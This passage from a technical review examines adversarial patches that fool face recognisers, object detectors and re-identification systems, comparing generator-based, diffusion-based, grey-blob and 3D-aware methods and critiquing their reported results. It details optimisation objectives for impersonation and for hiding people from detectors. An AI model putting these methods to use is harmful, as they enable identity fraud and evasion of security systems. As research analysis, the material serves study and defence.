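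| Model and target | TAP-TIDIMv2 | GenAP-DI |
|---|---|---|
| CosFace, target 1 | 16.8 | 27.2 |
| CosFace, target 2 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| CosFace, target 3 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| FaceNet, target 1 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| FaceNet, target 2 | −3.9 | 24.6 |
| FaceNet, target 3 | 32.2 | 33.4 |

GenAP-DI scored higher in five of the six comparisons, though two of the FaceNet results are nearly ties. The video frames all show one man from the front, so they give little evidence about other wearers or angles. The team also reported similarity scores but not how often those scores crossed the threshold. Yang and colleagues later used GenAP as a baseline for their own method. In their physical tests, GenAP's spectacles fooled CosFace in 42% to 58% of attempts.

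### What the generator has to know

If a generator helps by drawing facial features, one trained on something other than faces should do badly, whereas the training pictures shouldn't matter much if it helps merely by narrowing the search. The team tested this by running the same attack with StyleGAN2 networks trained on different pictures, and with other generators and latent spaces. All the figures are for impersonation on CelebA-HQ with ArcFace as the surrogate.

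| Generator and space searched | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, random weights, W+ and noise | 26.25% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| StyleGAN2 trained on cars, W+ and noise | 98.50% | 9.50% | 10.75% |
| StyleGAN2 trained on faces, W+ and noise | 100.00% | 58.25% | 46.25% |
| StyleGAN2 trained on faces, W+ only | 100.00% | 57.50% | 46.25% |
| StyleGAN2 trained on faces, W only | 95.75% | 47.75% | 38.25% |
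| StyleGAN2 trained on faces, Z only | 41.75% | 11.25% | 8.00% |
| StyleGAN2 trained on faces, noise only | 20.75% | 5.00% | 4.50% |
| StyleGAN trained on faces, W+ and noise | 100.00% | 55.00% | 42.50% |
| ProGAN trained on faces | 67.50% | 23.75% | 21.25% |

The car generator is the most informative case. It has the same design as the face generator and gives the attacker the same kinds of numbers to adjust. Its patches fooled ArcFace in 98.50% of cases, so it had ample capacity, but they transferred to CosFace in only 9.50%. TAP-MIM, which uses no generator, reached 31.00%, so restricting patches to the wrong kind of picture was worse for transfer than not restricting them at all.

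Comparing the face generator's own latent spaces also gives no support to the idea that a smaller search space is enough to make patches transfer. Z restricts the search more tightly than W or W+, but patches from Z transferred least well. Their success rate on CosFace was about a quarter of their rate on ArcFace, compared with a half for W and more than a half for W+. This comparison is rough, because a patch that barely passes ArcFace's threshold is less likely to pass another model's.

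The generator's design seems to matter as well as its training on faces. Patches from ProGAN, an older generator trained on faces, fooled ArcFace in only 67.50% of cases. The team suspected that the layered design of the StyleGAN networks makes effective patches easier to find.

A related experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that the useful content depends on the task. They placed square patches on tiny pictures from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and tried to make classifiers report a chosen class. They made the patches with a generator that can draw a requested class, and set it to draw the target class. A patch covering 14% of the picture fooled four unseen classifiers 42% to 59% of the time, compared with 21% to 35% for TAP-TIDIM. Without optimisation, the generator's picture of the target class succeeded only 12% to 13% of the time, so the search again added a good deal to what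 the content achieved alone.

Success is harder to interpret when the patch is large. When the patch covered 56% of the picture, an unoptimised drawing of the target class led the unseen classifiers to report that class about four times in five. This is hardly an error, since the drawing fills more than half of the picture. With a small patch on the larger pictures of ImageNet, the generator had less capacity to fool even the surrogate. It succeeded in 2.0% of cases, compared with 50.1% for TAP-TIDIM, and neither method's patches transferred.

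### Could smoothness explain it?

Latent-space optimisation has since improved transfer without a generator specialised in the target's subject. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) used the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a latent code and redraws the picture from that code. They adjusted the codes of ordinary photographs to make ResNet-50 misclassify them, then tested the redrawn pictures on four vision transformers, a different type of network. The attack succeeded 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best rival method.

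They attribute this to spatial frequency. Pixel-space attacks produce fine, noisy texture, and different networks respond to it differently. The autoencoder tends to turn a change in the code into broad, gradual changes across the picture, which are more likely to affect every network. The same explanation might apply to GenAP, whose generator also draws smooth shapes more readily than noise.

Some of the gain in transfer that Shaar and colleagues report may come from larger changes rather than smoother ones. Their attack penalises changes of more than 16 levels per pixel but does not forbid them. They measure closeness to the original photograph by PSNR, on which higher is closer. Changing every pixel by the full 16 levels would give a PSNR of about 24.1, and their attack averages 22.3. Its pictures therefore differ from the originals by more than a strict limit would allow, though some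 of the difference comes from imperfect redrawing. In their tests, smoothing the changes to the code during the search brought the pictures closer to the originals but cut average success from 96.8% to 82.0%.

Smoothness also explains GenAP's results poorly. A car generator produces coherent shapes and shading too, yet its patches transferred worse than patches optimised directly as pixels. If smoothness were what mattered, smooth car parts would probably not transfer so much worse than smooth eyebrows. The comparison is indirect, though, because Xiao and colleagues did not measure the frequencies in their patches.

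Searching a latent space does not guarantee that patches will transfer, as newer work with diffusion models confirms. In *SAP-DIFF*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched the latent space of Stable Diffusion for patches shaped like a face mask. The patches succeeded in more than 93% of cases on the models used to optimise them. But patches optimised on FaceNet alone succeeded in only 3.5% of cases on Face++, 0% on AliYun and 6% on iFLYTEK, all commercial services. This failure is consistent with the need for a face generator, since Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures of all kinds. The use of FaceNet may also explain it, because GenAP's patches transferred poorly from FaceNet too.

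Optimising on FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace together raised the three figures to 75.5%, 5.5% and 19.5%. The improvement on Face++ is large, and the team suggests that the Face++ model may resemble one of the surrogates. *DiffAttack* (2026), which edits the whole face, also uses three surrogates together. Both methods try to improve transfer by adding models as well as by choosing a search space. Yao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that adding models helps because an average over more, and more varied, surrogates is a better estimate of the average over all models.

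*SAP-DIFF* also lists success rates for GenAP, but they are not a replication. They match the best 2021 figures for each model to the second decimal place, and several could not have come from the 500 pairs used in the newer study. A rate of 58.25%, for example, would mean 291.25 successful pairs.

### A grey patch that also transfers

The strongest challenge to the need for a face generator is a much simpler patch, the Gaussian Patch (GaP), which Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. It is a grey rectangle worn on the forehead, with a pattern of soft-edged elliptical blobs mirrored left and right. At each step, the program tries a batch of random blobs and adds the one that most reduces ArcFace's similarity score between the wearer's patched and unpatched photographs. It uses only these scores, from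 some 10,000 to 20,000 queries, without gradients or a generator.

The goal was dodging. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the results were:

| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace (surrogate) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Piece of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

In the middle row, a piece of someone else's forehead, with no optimisation, defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of cases. GaP's optimisation added 75 points on ArcFace, but only about 41 on SphereFace and 18 on FaceNet, both older models. Almost any textured patch could therefore have achieved most of GaP's success on FaceNet. FaceNet was also the easier target for GenAP, and even TAP-TIDIM dodged it in 70.50% of cases. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test CosFace or a commercial service.

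Ten people also wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera and moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. This is a better physical test than GenAP's, which used one volunteer, but it includes no frames with a plain rectangle or a piece of forehead instead of the patch, so we don't know how much the optimised pattern contributed.

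GaP supports the general case for restricting the search. When the team allowed colour, success on FaceNet fell from 86.4% to 58.2%, even though every grey patch was still available. Overfitting could explain some of that drop, but success on ArcFace also fell, from 80.7% to 70.1%, which suggests that the random search worked less well with more options.

GaP shows that a patch can transfer without facial features. Smooth grey blobs were enough for dodging, at least against two older models. This does not contradict the result with the car generator, because Xiao and colleagues tested that generator only for impersonation. Dodging is usually easier, and the same crude pattern above the eyebrows may well disturb different models. No one has tested whether a car generator would also work for dodging.

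## Do patches from a generator look natural, and does that weaken them?

Researchers search a generator's latent space partly for better transfer and partly to make patches look natural. Pixel-space patches tend to be garish jumbles of colour, while a generator trained on photographs should produce something that looks like a photograph. The best evidence comes from studies that used patches to hide people from object detectors and asked volunteers how natural the patches looked. Volunteers rated the generated patches as far more natural than pixel-space ones, but less natural than real photographs. The generated patches were weaker than pixel-space ones in most direct comparisons.

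### What "natural" can mean

Papers on this subject call a patch natural if it resembles the generator's training images, if people judge it natural when they see it as a picture, or if nobody notices it in use. A patch often has some of these properties without the others. A generator can produce a smeared, half-formed dog that resembles none of the dogs in its training images. A spectacle-shaped piece cut from a generated face, as in GenAP, may contain realistic eyebrows but look wrong on a wearer with a different skin tone or under different lighting. A photograph of a dog is unremarkable on a T-shirt but very conspicuous on a forehead. An abstract pattern on a T-shirt might attract no attention, though few people would call it a natural image.

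Most studies optimise patches to resemble the training images and then ask people to judge the picture. None of the patch experiments below tested whether a guard or passer-by would notice someone wearing the patch.

### How a search drifts away from realistic images

BigGAN generates an image of a requested class of object from a code of 120 numbers. During training, each number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so almost all of them lie between −4 and 4. BigGAN learns to produce convincing images from codes like these. An attack objective doesn't reward realism, so if larger numbers keep lowering the detector's score, the search keeps increasing them and the image deteriorates.

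The simplest remedy is a limit on the code. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, clip every number in the code z after each step:

zᵢ ← min(max(zᵢ, −τ), τ)

A smaller clipping threshold τ keeps the search closer to the latent codes used to train the generator. The usual setting was τ = 50, which is very loose because values in those codes rarely exceed 4, so clipping alone can't guarantee a realistic picture.

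Truncation, which Karras and colleagues used to improve StyleGAN's pictures, pulls a code towards the average code w̄ instead of cutting it off:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 0.7, the latent code moves 30% of the way to the average. This makes the picture more typical but gives an attacker a narrower range of pictures to choose from.

A smoothness loss acts on the picture itself. The usual choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

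L_tv = Σ √((Pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Pᵢ,ⱼ)² + (Pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Pᵢ,ⱼ)²)

where Pᵢ,ⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j. Penalising this sum discourages speckle, but it doesn't make a picture natural, since a plain grey square has a total variation of zero. Pixel-space attacks on detectors also use the penalty, so it can't explain why people prefer the generated patches.

### Hiding people with a picture of a dog

An object detector outputs many boxes. For each box it gives the probability that the box contains an object and the probability that the object belongs to a given class, such as "person". Hu and colleagues pasted a BigGAN dog onto the clothing of people in street photographs and adjusted the code to minimise

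L = L_det + 0.1 L_tv

L_det is the highest product of the two probabilities for "person" among the boxes in each photograph, averaged over all the photographs. Lowering it suppresses the most confident detection in each photograph first.

They measured the attack by mean average precision (mAP), a score for how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. They treated the detector's output on unpatched photographs as correct, so it scored 100% without a patch, and a lower score means a stronger attack. For comparison, they used a pixel-space patch that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published in 2019. The first two patches below both used YOLOv2 as the surrogate detector.

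| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-space | 2.13% | 22.51% | 8.74% | 12.89% | 3.25% | 39.41% |
| BigGAN dog | 12.06% | 43.50% | 32.12% | 50.56% | 24.89% | 52.54% |
| Plain grey | 72.66% | 74.17% | 67.52% | 66.52% | 64.74% | 61.54% |

The dog patch was much more effective than a grey square, but the pixel-space patch was stronger on every detector. Over the five unseen detectors, the pixel-space patch averaged 17.4% and the dog patch 40.7%, where lower is stronger. Hu and colleagues also optimised separate dog patches on each of these five detectors, but the pixel-space patch, optimised only on YOLOv2, still did better on all five.

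This is the opposite of GenAP's result. The difference in content may explain why, because a dog has little to do with how a detector recognises people, just as car parts had little to do with faces.

Hu and colleagues think a patch inevitably gets weaker as it looks more natural. Detectors train on huge collections of photographs and learn to ignore most natural variation, so a more natural patch is closer to what they already ignore. To support this, Hu and colleagues made five patches with different limits on the latent code and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. The less natural patches were stronger.

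A simpler possible explanation for this result is that a looser limit gives the search more patches to choose from, so the best one should be stronger whether or not it looks natural. The choice of generator also mattered a great deal. Anime faces from StyleGAN2 left YOLOv4-tiny with an mAP of 34% to 40%, compared with 8.67% for the best dog patch. It would be odd to attribute this difference to anime faces being more natural than dogs.

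The 8.67% is a favourable result. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports an average of 14.95% across three random starting codes, with a standard deviation of 4.44 points, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

### What volunteers thought of the dogs

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys with 24 people each. The first mixed three of their own patches with 12 published pixel-space ones, and participants voted for those that looked natural. Among the examples printed in the paper, 66.7% and 75.0% of participants voted for two dog patches, 8.3% for the patch by Thys and colleagues, and 50.0% for another pixel-space patch. In the second survey, every participant judged a real photograph of a dog natural, and 62.5% judged a generated one natural.

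These surveys showed the patches as pictures, which is reasonable for something printed on a T-shirt, but a patch's size also matters in use. Hu and colleagues scaled the patch relative to the person's bounding box and measured how well YOLOv4-tiny detected people. Average precision was 1.64% at a scale of 0.3, 17.27% at 0.2, and 74.60% at 0.1. A patch small enough to escape notice may therefore have little effect, however realistic it looks.

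They also had someone wear the printed dog about two metres from a webcam, next to a person in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny found the person in the ordinary shirt every time, but found the wearer in only about 24% of cases in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway and 43% to 44% outdoors. In a further outdoor test in the same supplement, the detection rate rose from 50.5% when the wearer faced the camera to 82.4% when the wearer's body turned.

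Optimising the patch to withstand such changes helped little. The team applied several random changes at once during optimisation, including rotation, blur and occlusion. Under those changes, the detector's mAP was 60.44% with the resulting patch and 63.37% with a patch optimised without them. The team suspects that the latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that withstands all the changes together.

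### Training a GAN on the attack, or using a finished one

The generator in these experiments stayed fixed. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) compared this with training the generator and the patch together. The task also differed, because a single patch at a fixed position had to suppress detection of every object in the picture, including objects the patch didn't cover.

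Joint training used DCGAN, a small early GAN, and 1,385 photographs of flowers. The result depended on the order of the updates. With one generator update per step, the patches were distorted and had no effect on nearby objects. Adding a second update, driven by the detector's loss, kept the patches looking like flowers, but the attack was weaker than with pixel-space patches. Updating the generator after both the discriminator and the patch suppressed more objects, but the patches no longer resembled flowers.

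Using a pretrained generator eventually gave better pictures. In early attempts, the DCGAN flower grew darker as the search continued, and a BigGAN daisy turned completely black after 7,000 rounds. The black patch still stopped the detector from finding the person beside it.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing random values into the patch at each round turned the DCGAN flower into noise, but kept the BigGAN daisy visible on a black background. Randomly varying the patch's brightness, contrast and noise before pasting it in worked better, and gave a daisy in what looks like a field. The second remedy slightly weakened the attack for the DCGAN flower.

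They then optimised patches to work on many photographs at once and tested them on 45 new photographs. The table gives mAP over all classes and average precision for people alone.

| Patch | mAP, all classes | Precision, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 80.3% |
| Plain black square | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Pixel-space | 3.4% | 28.4% |
| Fixed BigGAN, varied brightness and contrast (two versions) | 4.4% and 4.1% | 39.3% and 32.0% |
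| Fixed DCGAN, varied brightness and contrast | 3.8% | 41.2% |
| GAN trained together with the patch | 3.9% | 46.0% |

A black square alone lowers mAP to 4.2%, so this score is almost useless for judging the optimisation. Pavlitskaya and colleagues call the BigGAN patches the most natural-looking and, relying on mAP, the least effective. In precision for people, however, the better BigGAN daisy, at 32.0%, came close to the pixel-space patch and beat every other generated one. The trade-off between appearance and strength is therefore less clear here than their conclusion suggests. They also judged appearance themselves, without surveying anyone.

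### Searching without gradients

A small search space is a limitation for an attacker who has the detector's gradients, but an advantage for one who has to estimate them. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, attacked detectors using only the confidence scores they return. Their method is an evolution strategy. At each round the program adds n random nudges ε₁, …, εₙ to the BigGAN code, draws a patch from each, and records the resulting losses L₁, …, Lₙ. It then estimates the gradient as

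g = (1 / nσ) Σ Lᵢεᵢ

where σ is the size of the nudges. Nudges that produce a high loss contribute most to the sum, and the code moves the other way.

According to the paper, the search has to adjust about 120 numbers in latent space, compared with 196,608 in pixel space. Nudging each latent number up and down once would take 240 patches per round, but the team needed only 50 to 110. In pixel space, even 110 random nudges give an extremely poor estimate of the gradient.

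The results show how much this matters. The table gives average precision for people, with the best setting of each evolution strategy.

| Detector | No patch | Evolution, latent space | Evolution, pixel space | Gradients, latent space | Gradients, pixel space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 23.2% | 77.7% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 16.3% | 77.9% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
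| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 28.6% | 71.8% | 36.1% | 25.6% |
| SSD-L | 72.4% | 37.2% | 67.2% | 35.9% | 43.7% |
| L-DETR | 95.4% | 57.3% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

Without gradients, the latent search was far stronger than the pixel-space evolution strategy on every detector. Other black-box pixel-space methods did better than that strategy but still fell well short of the latent search. With gradients, the pixel-space search did better on four of the five detectors, which agrees with Hu and colleagues. The L-DETR row is suspicious, because an attacker with gradients should not do so much worse than one without. Lapid and colleagues ran the gradient methods with default settings but chose the best of eight settings for their own method, which may explain part of the difference.

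Many of their patches also drifted away from natural images and looked highly abstract, so the team clipped the latent code at τ = 10 and added an image-classifier loss that favours patches resembling a chosen class. Doubling the weight on this loss weakened the best attack on all five detectors by a modest 2.3 to 5.7 points, which is fairly direct evidence that making a patch recognisable weakens it slightly.

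Forty people then rated nine patches for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 7. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the ratings averaged 72.3% for the evolved patches, 59.6% for those of Hu and colleagues and 14.6% for pixel-space patches. One patch scored 0% and another 100%, which suggests that the conversion stretched the ratings to fill the scale. If so, the scores would rank these nine patches against each other but would not measure how natural any of them looked. The ranking is also fragile because each method had only three patches, and those by Hu and colleagues scored 25%, 54% and 100%.

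### Do diffusion models improve the trade?

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, remove noise from a compressed code, which a decoder then turns into an image. An attacker can change the code before, during or after the denoising. Earlier changes go through more denoising, which makes the final image more likely to resemble the model's normal output.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, change the code at the very start. Their Latent Diffusion Patch comes from a model trained on about 5,000 photographs of cats. The search adjusts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the starting noise, then draws

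z = μ + σε

where ε is ordinary random noise. The model expects noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the objective includes a penalty for departing from it:

L_KL = ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and grows as either moves away from these values. The paper prints μ instead of μ², which is presumably a misprint because it would reward large negative means. The penalty serves the same purpose as the limit on a GAN's code, but grows gradually instead of cutting values off.

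In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) first have Stable Diffusion draw a picture from a text prompt, such as "dog". In each round, they add noise to about the halfway level, remove it in three steps under the same prompt, and paste the result onto photographs of people. They then pass the gradient of the detector's score back through the denoising to update the patch. Using much less noise produced patches that looked like those of Hu and colleagues, while using much more made the gradient fade away.

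All the results below are mAP on the same test photographs. The BigGAN and diffusion patches were optimised separately for each detector, while the pixel-space column shows results for a single patch optimised on YOLOv2.

| Detector | Pixel-space | BigGAN | Lin and colleagues | Latent Diffusion Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13% | 12.06% | 11.62% | 11.73% |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51% | 34.93% | 28.53% | 31.96% |
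| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74% | 10.02% | 8.31% | 13.36% |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89% | 22.63% | 14.47% | 26.34% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25% | 8.67% | 8.45% | 15.48% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41% | 42.47% | 37.81% | not tested |

Lin and colleagues' diffusion method outperformed BigGAN on all six detectors, though by less than half a percentage point on two of them. The Latent Diffusion Patch outperformed BigGAN on only two of five detectors, and its YOLOv4 result is uncertain because Chen and colleagues report 26.34% in one table and 19.34% in another. The pixel-space patch was optimised only against YOLOv2, yet it matched or beat both diffusion methods on almost every detector.

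Diffusion did not improve transfer between detectors either. Lin and colleagues optimised their patch on YOLOv4-tiny alone, and it left nine detectors with an average mAP of 38.35%, compared with 36.99% for the BigGAN dog patch and 19.86% for the pixel-space patch.

The diffusion patches' advantage was their more natural appearance. Lin and colleagues surveyed 114 participants, and on average 69.29% judged the diffusion patches natural, compared with 14.03% for the BigGAN patches and 2.63% for the pixel-space patch. Real pictures scored almost 100%. When participants compared a diffusion patch with a BigGAN patch optimised on the same detector, they preferred the diffusion patch 80.8% of the time.

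One result from the same paper suggests that a patch can look natural without being much weaker. Removing the text prompt from the search made the patch lose its natural look but barely changed the mAP on YOLOv4-tiny, from 8.45% to 8.21%. The prompt had kept the picture recognisable while hardly weakening the attack. This was a single white-box comparison, but it suggests that some patches look unnatural only because nothing in the search discourages it.

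### Why the ratings don't line up

Surveys of the BigGAN patches by Hu and colleagues gave very different scores.

| Survey | Participants | Pixel-space patch | BigGAN patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 24 | 8.3% | 62.5% to 75.0% |
| Lapid and colleagues | 40 | 14.6% | 59.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 114 | 2.63% | 14.03% |

The surveys rank the patches in the same order but differ on how natural the BigGAN patches look. They used different examples and scales, and Lin and colleagues first showed participants what they meant by a naturalistic patch. The other pictures in a survey probably matter too, since a slightly deformed dog looks better beside coloured noise than beside a sharp diffusion image. The Latent Diffusion Patch's score of 87.3 out of 100 from 30 people therefore can't show that it looks better than the patches of Lin and colleagues, which scored 69.29%. The team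 that ran each survey had also designed the method that scored highest in it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, criticise the practice of each team running its own evaluation, which they say leads to errors, bias and inconsistency. They built a shared dataset of human ratings for attacks in driving scenes and also recorded where people looked. Gaze tests more directly than ratings whether people notice a patch, but a driving dataset doesn't show how natural patches look on clothes or faces.

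### Diffusion patches on faces and pedestrians

The face patches of *SAP-DIFF*, whose poor transfer to commercial services the previous section described, start from a blend of two people. Wang and colleagues compress photographs of the wearer and the target into Stable Diffusion's latent space, run the denoising backwards for five steps, and mix the two codes:

p₀ = (1 − α) × wearer's code + α × target's code

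Each round then takes one denoising step and one gradient step on three losses. The attack loss falls as the patched face becomes more similar to the target's in the recogniser's feature space. The directional loss falls as the change in the patch's code aligns more closely with the direction from the wearer's face to the target's. The attention loss penalises the diffusion model's reliance on particular features of the wearer's face. On ArcFace, impersonation succeeded in 98.0% of cases with all three losses, 81.8% without the attention loss and 54.6% without the directional loss. Much of the method's strength therefore comes from the directional loss, which steers the patch towards the target's features.

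Wang and colleagues call their attack black-box and report an average of 11 to 54 queries per success. But their published algorithm uses the gradient of the attack loss through the face recogniser, and they don't explain how to obtain that gradient from the recogniser's outputs alone. Lapid and colleagues needed up to 110,000 queries to optimise a much smaller latent code, though their patch had to work on many photographs. Wang and colleagues' success rates of over 93% are better read as white-box results, which makes their comparison with GenAP unequal because the GenAP figures in the paper are for transfer attacks. They also describe their patches as imperceptible but didn't test this with human viewers.

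Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, change the code after the denoising. They train one network that looks at photographs of the wearer and the target and outputs a patch in a single pass, so new people require no new optimisation. In the naturalistic version, the network outputs a change δ, which the program adds to the finished latent code l before decoding:

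patch = decoder(l + δ)

Keeping the diffusion model fixed doesn't guarantee a realistic patch, although Claudel and colleagues argue that it does, because δ is added after the denoiser has finished. The decoder will also produce pictures from codes that the denoiser would never generate. Penalising unusual codes helps, but doesn't guarantee realism either.

Their main test was person re-identification, which means finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. Lower scores again mean a stronger attack.

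| Patch | mAP, OSNet (surrogate) | mAP, ResNet-50 (unseen) | Correct first match, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% | 97% |
| Random | 75% | 68% | 96% |
| Unrestricted | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Naturalistic | 5% | 43% | 87% |

The naturalistic patch lost little of its strength on the surrogate but most of it on the unseen model, where the system still ranked the right person first 87% of the time. Claudel and colleagues attribute the loss to the patch having less room to encode features that carry over to other models. The unrestricted patch may have transferred so well partly because both models had the same training data and objective. The study has no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether the restriction made the patch look more natural to people.

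The same paper reports a 27% success rate for impersonation against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ photographs, while Wang and colleagues report 96.40% for the same model and dataset. The figures are not comparable because Wang and colleagues optimised a separate patch, shaped like a face mask, for each pair of people, whereas Claudel and colleagues used one trained network for everyone and put its patch at a random position. It is also unclear whether the 27% refers to the naturalistic patches or the unrestricted ones.

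Other recent work on faces doesn't fill the gap. *Adv-TGD* (2026) describes a text-guided diffusion method. It tests transfer from three surrogate models to a fourth, as CLIP2Protect did, and reports image-fidelity scores alongside success rates. The patches in *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) are colourful, abstract overlays on the face, so using a diffusion model doesn't by itself make a patch look natural.

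## How is a patch made to work when the head turns?

A patch that fools a recogniser from the front may stop working when the wearer looks down or to one side. The flat transformations normally used in EOT do not reproduce these movements, so in 2022 Yang and colleagues optimised patches on views of a 3D reconstruction of the wearer's face. Their method, Face3DAdv, has a pixel-space and a latent-space version. Its results suggest that the 3D views mainly helped patches keep working on the surrogate as the pose changed, while the latent space mainly improved transfer, though this is only a rough separation of the two effects. The evidence covers head turns of at most 15 degrees, and most of it comes from the same simulator that produced the patches.

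### What flat transformations leave out

A head can turn left or right (yaw), nod up or down (pitch) or tilt towards a shoulder (roll). Roll only rotates the picture. The alignment step in a face recognition system largely undoes roll, shifts and changes of size, but yaw and pitch remain. The flat transformations common in EOT therefore cover changes that the system mostly removes.

Changes in the view of a flat patch can be modelled exactly with a homography, a warp that can turn a rectangle into any four-sided shape with straight sides. In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) used homographies to optimise flat patches against an image classifier over different ranges of yaw, then measured average success over a half-circle of viewing angles. For the five target classes that worked best, widening the training range from no yaw to 60 degrees on either side raised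 the average from 34% to 52%. But success fell steeply near 60 degrees and was almost always zero by 70, where a flat patch appears at about a third of its full width. Roll had no such limit, and training over the full circle raised average success from 8% to 81%.

A face also has relief, which matters at much smaller angles. Let x be a point's sideways distance from the middle of the face and z its distance forward. Seen by a distant camera after a turn of ψ degrees, the point appears at

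x′ = x cos ψ + z sin ψ

Suppose two points on a face lie 50 mm to either side of the middle, and the bridge of the nose lies halfway between them and 30 mm further forward. After the head turns 15 degrees, the outer points appear 48 mm from the centre, so foreshortening has little effect. But the bridge shifts by 8 mm, so it appears 41 mm from one outer point and 56 mm from the other. Rotating, shifting or rescaling a flat picture would leave the bridge halfway between the outer points. A homography could move it off centre, but no single homography fits a whole face, because its points lie at many depths.

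*Adversarial Sticker* (2021) modelled how a sticker bends on the cheek. Without the curvature in the model, its physical attacks were much weaker on turning heads. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still lists the 3D shape and movement of faces as weaknesses of stickers optimised with EOT.

EOT can also use 3D changes. Athalye and colleagues rendered their turtle in many poses during the optimisation. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026), a paper on video-game cheating, calls this variant expectation over renderings. Athalye and colleagues already had a 3D model of the turtle, but for a face there is often only a photograph.

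### Getting a 3D face from one photograph

To make a patch work when the head turns, Yang and colleagues used LiftedGAN, an early 3D-aware GAN introduced in *Lifting 2D StyleGAN for 3D-Aware Face Generation* (Shi, Aggarwal and Jain, 2020). LiftedGAN adds five networks to a trained StyleGAN2. One converts a latent code into the code for the same face seen from the front under neutral light. StyleGAN2 generates this frontal face, which is used as the texture that colours the 3D shape. Another network outputs a depth map, which gives the distance of each texture pixel from the camera. Two small networks estimate the viewpoint and lighting of the original image. The fifth outputs a map that keeps pixels near the border still, so that the background does not turn with the head. A differentiable renderer combines these parts into an image from any chosen angle.

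Shi and colleagues trained LiftedGAN without 3D scans, using StyleGAN2 as the teacher. LiftedGAN learned to reproduce StyleGAN2's pictures, using the assumption that faces are roughly symmetrical. It also turned each 3D face to a random new angle, found a latent code for the same face at that angle, and used StyleGAN2 to generate a picture from that code. Training adjusted the depth network to reduce any mismatch between the rendered picture and StyleGAN2's.

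The results were less realistic than StyleGAN2's own pictures (FID 29.81 versus 12.72). The training angles covered 45 degrees of yaw to either side but only 10 degrees of pitch up or down.

### How Face3DAdv optimises a patch

Face3DAdv begins with GAN inversion. Let x be the wearer's photograph and x′ the picture that LiftedGAN renders from a latent code, seen from the front under neutral light. The program adjusts the code for 300 steps to minimise

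D(x′, x) + λ‖x′ − x‖₁

where D is the squared distance between the two feature vectors. The first term keeps the face recognisable as the same person, and the second keeps the pixel colours close. Yang and colleagues used absolute colour differences because squared ones can blur the texture. The finished code gives a shape s and a texture t.

Next, Yang and colleagues kept the shape of the wearer's face fixed and optimised only the masked part of the texture. If the search also changed the shape inside the mask, that region would drift out of line with the rest of the face over many steps and weaken the attack. In the simulator, the patch behaves like paint on the skin. Simulated spectacles, for example, have no thickness and don't stand away from the face.

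Let R(s, t; V, L) be the picture of this face from viewpoint V under lighting L, and let b be a photograph of the target person. For impersonation, the program minimises

average of D(R(s, t; V, L), b) over V and L

and for dodging it maximises the same average, with another photograph of the wearer as b. It can also apply flat transformations to the rendered pictures. Since every view shows one texture on one fixed surface, the patch automatically looks like a single object as the camera moves. The optimisation has to supply the other half of view consistency, which is that the patch keeps its effect.

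Ordinary EOT chooses its random conditions without regard to difficulty. Face3DAdv uses importance sampling, which draws difficult conditions more often. At each step, the program computes the loss J for 20 candidate combinations of view and lighting, then draws 10 of them with probability

P(V, L) = exp(J(V, L)) / Σ exp(J)

where the sum runs over the candidates. For impersonation J is the distance D, so if one view has a distance of 1.4 and another 1.0, the first is about 1.5 times as likely to enter the step.

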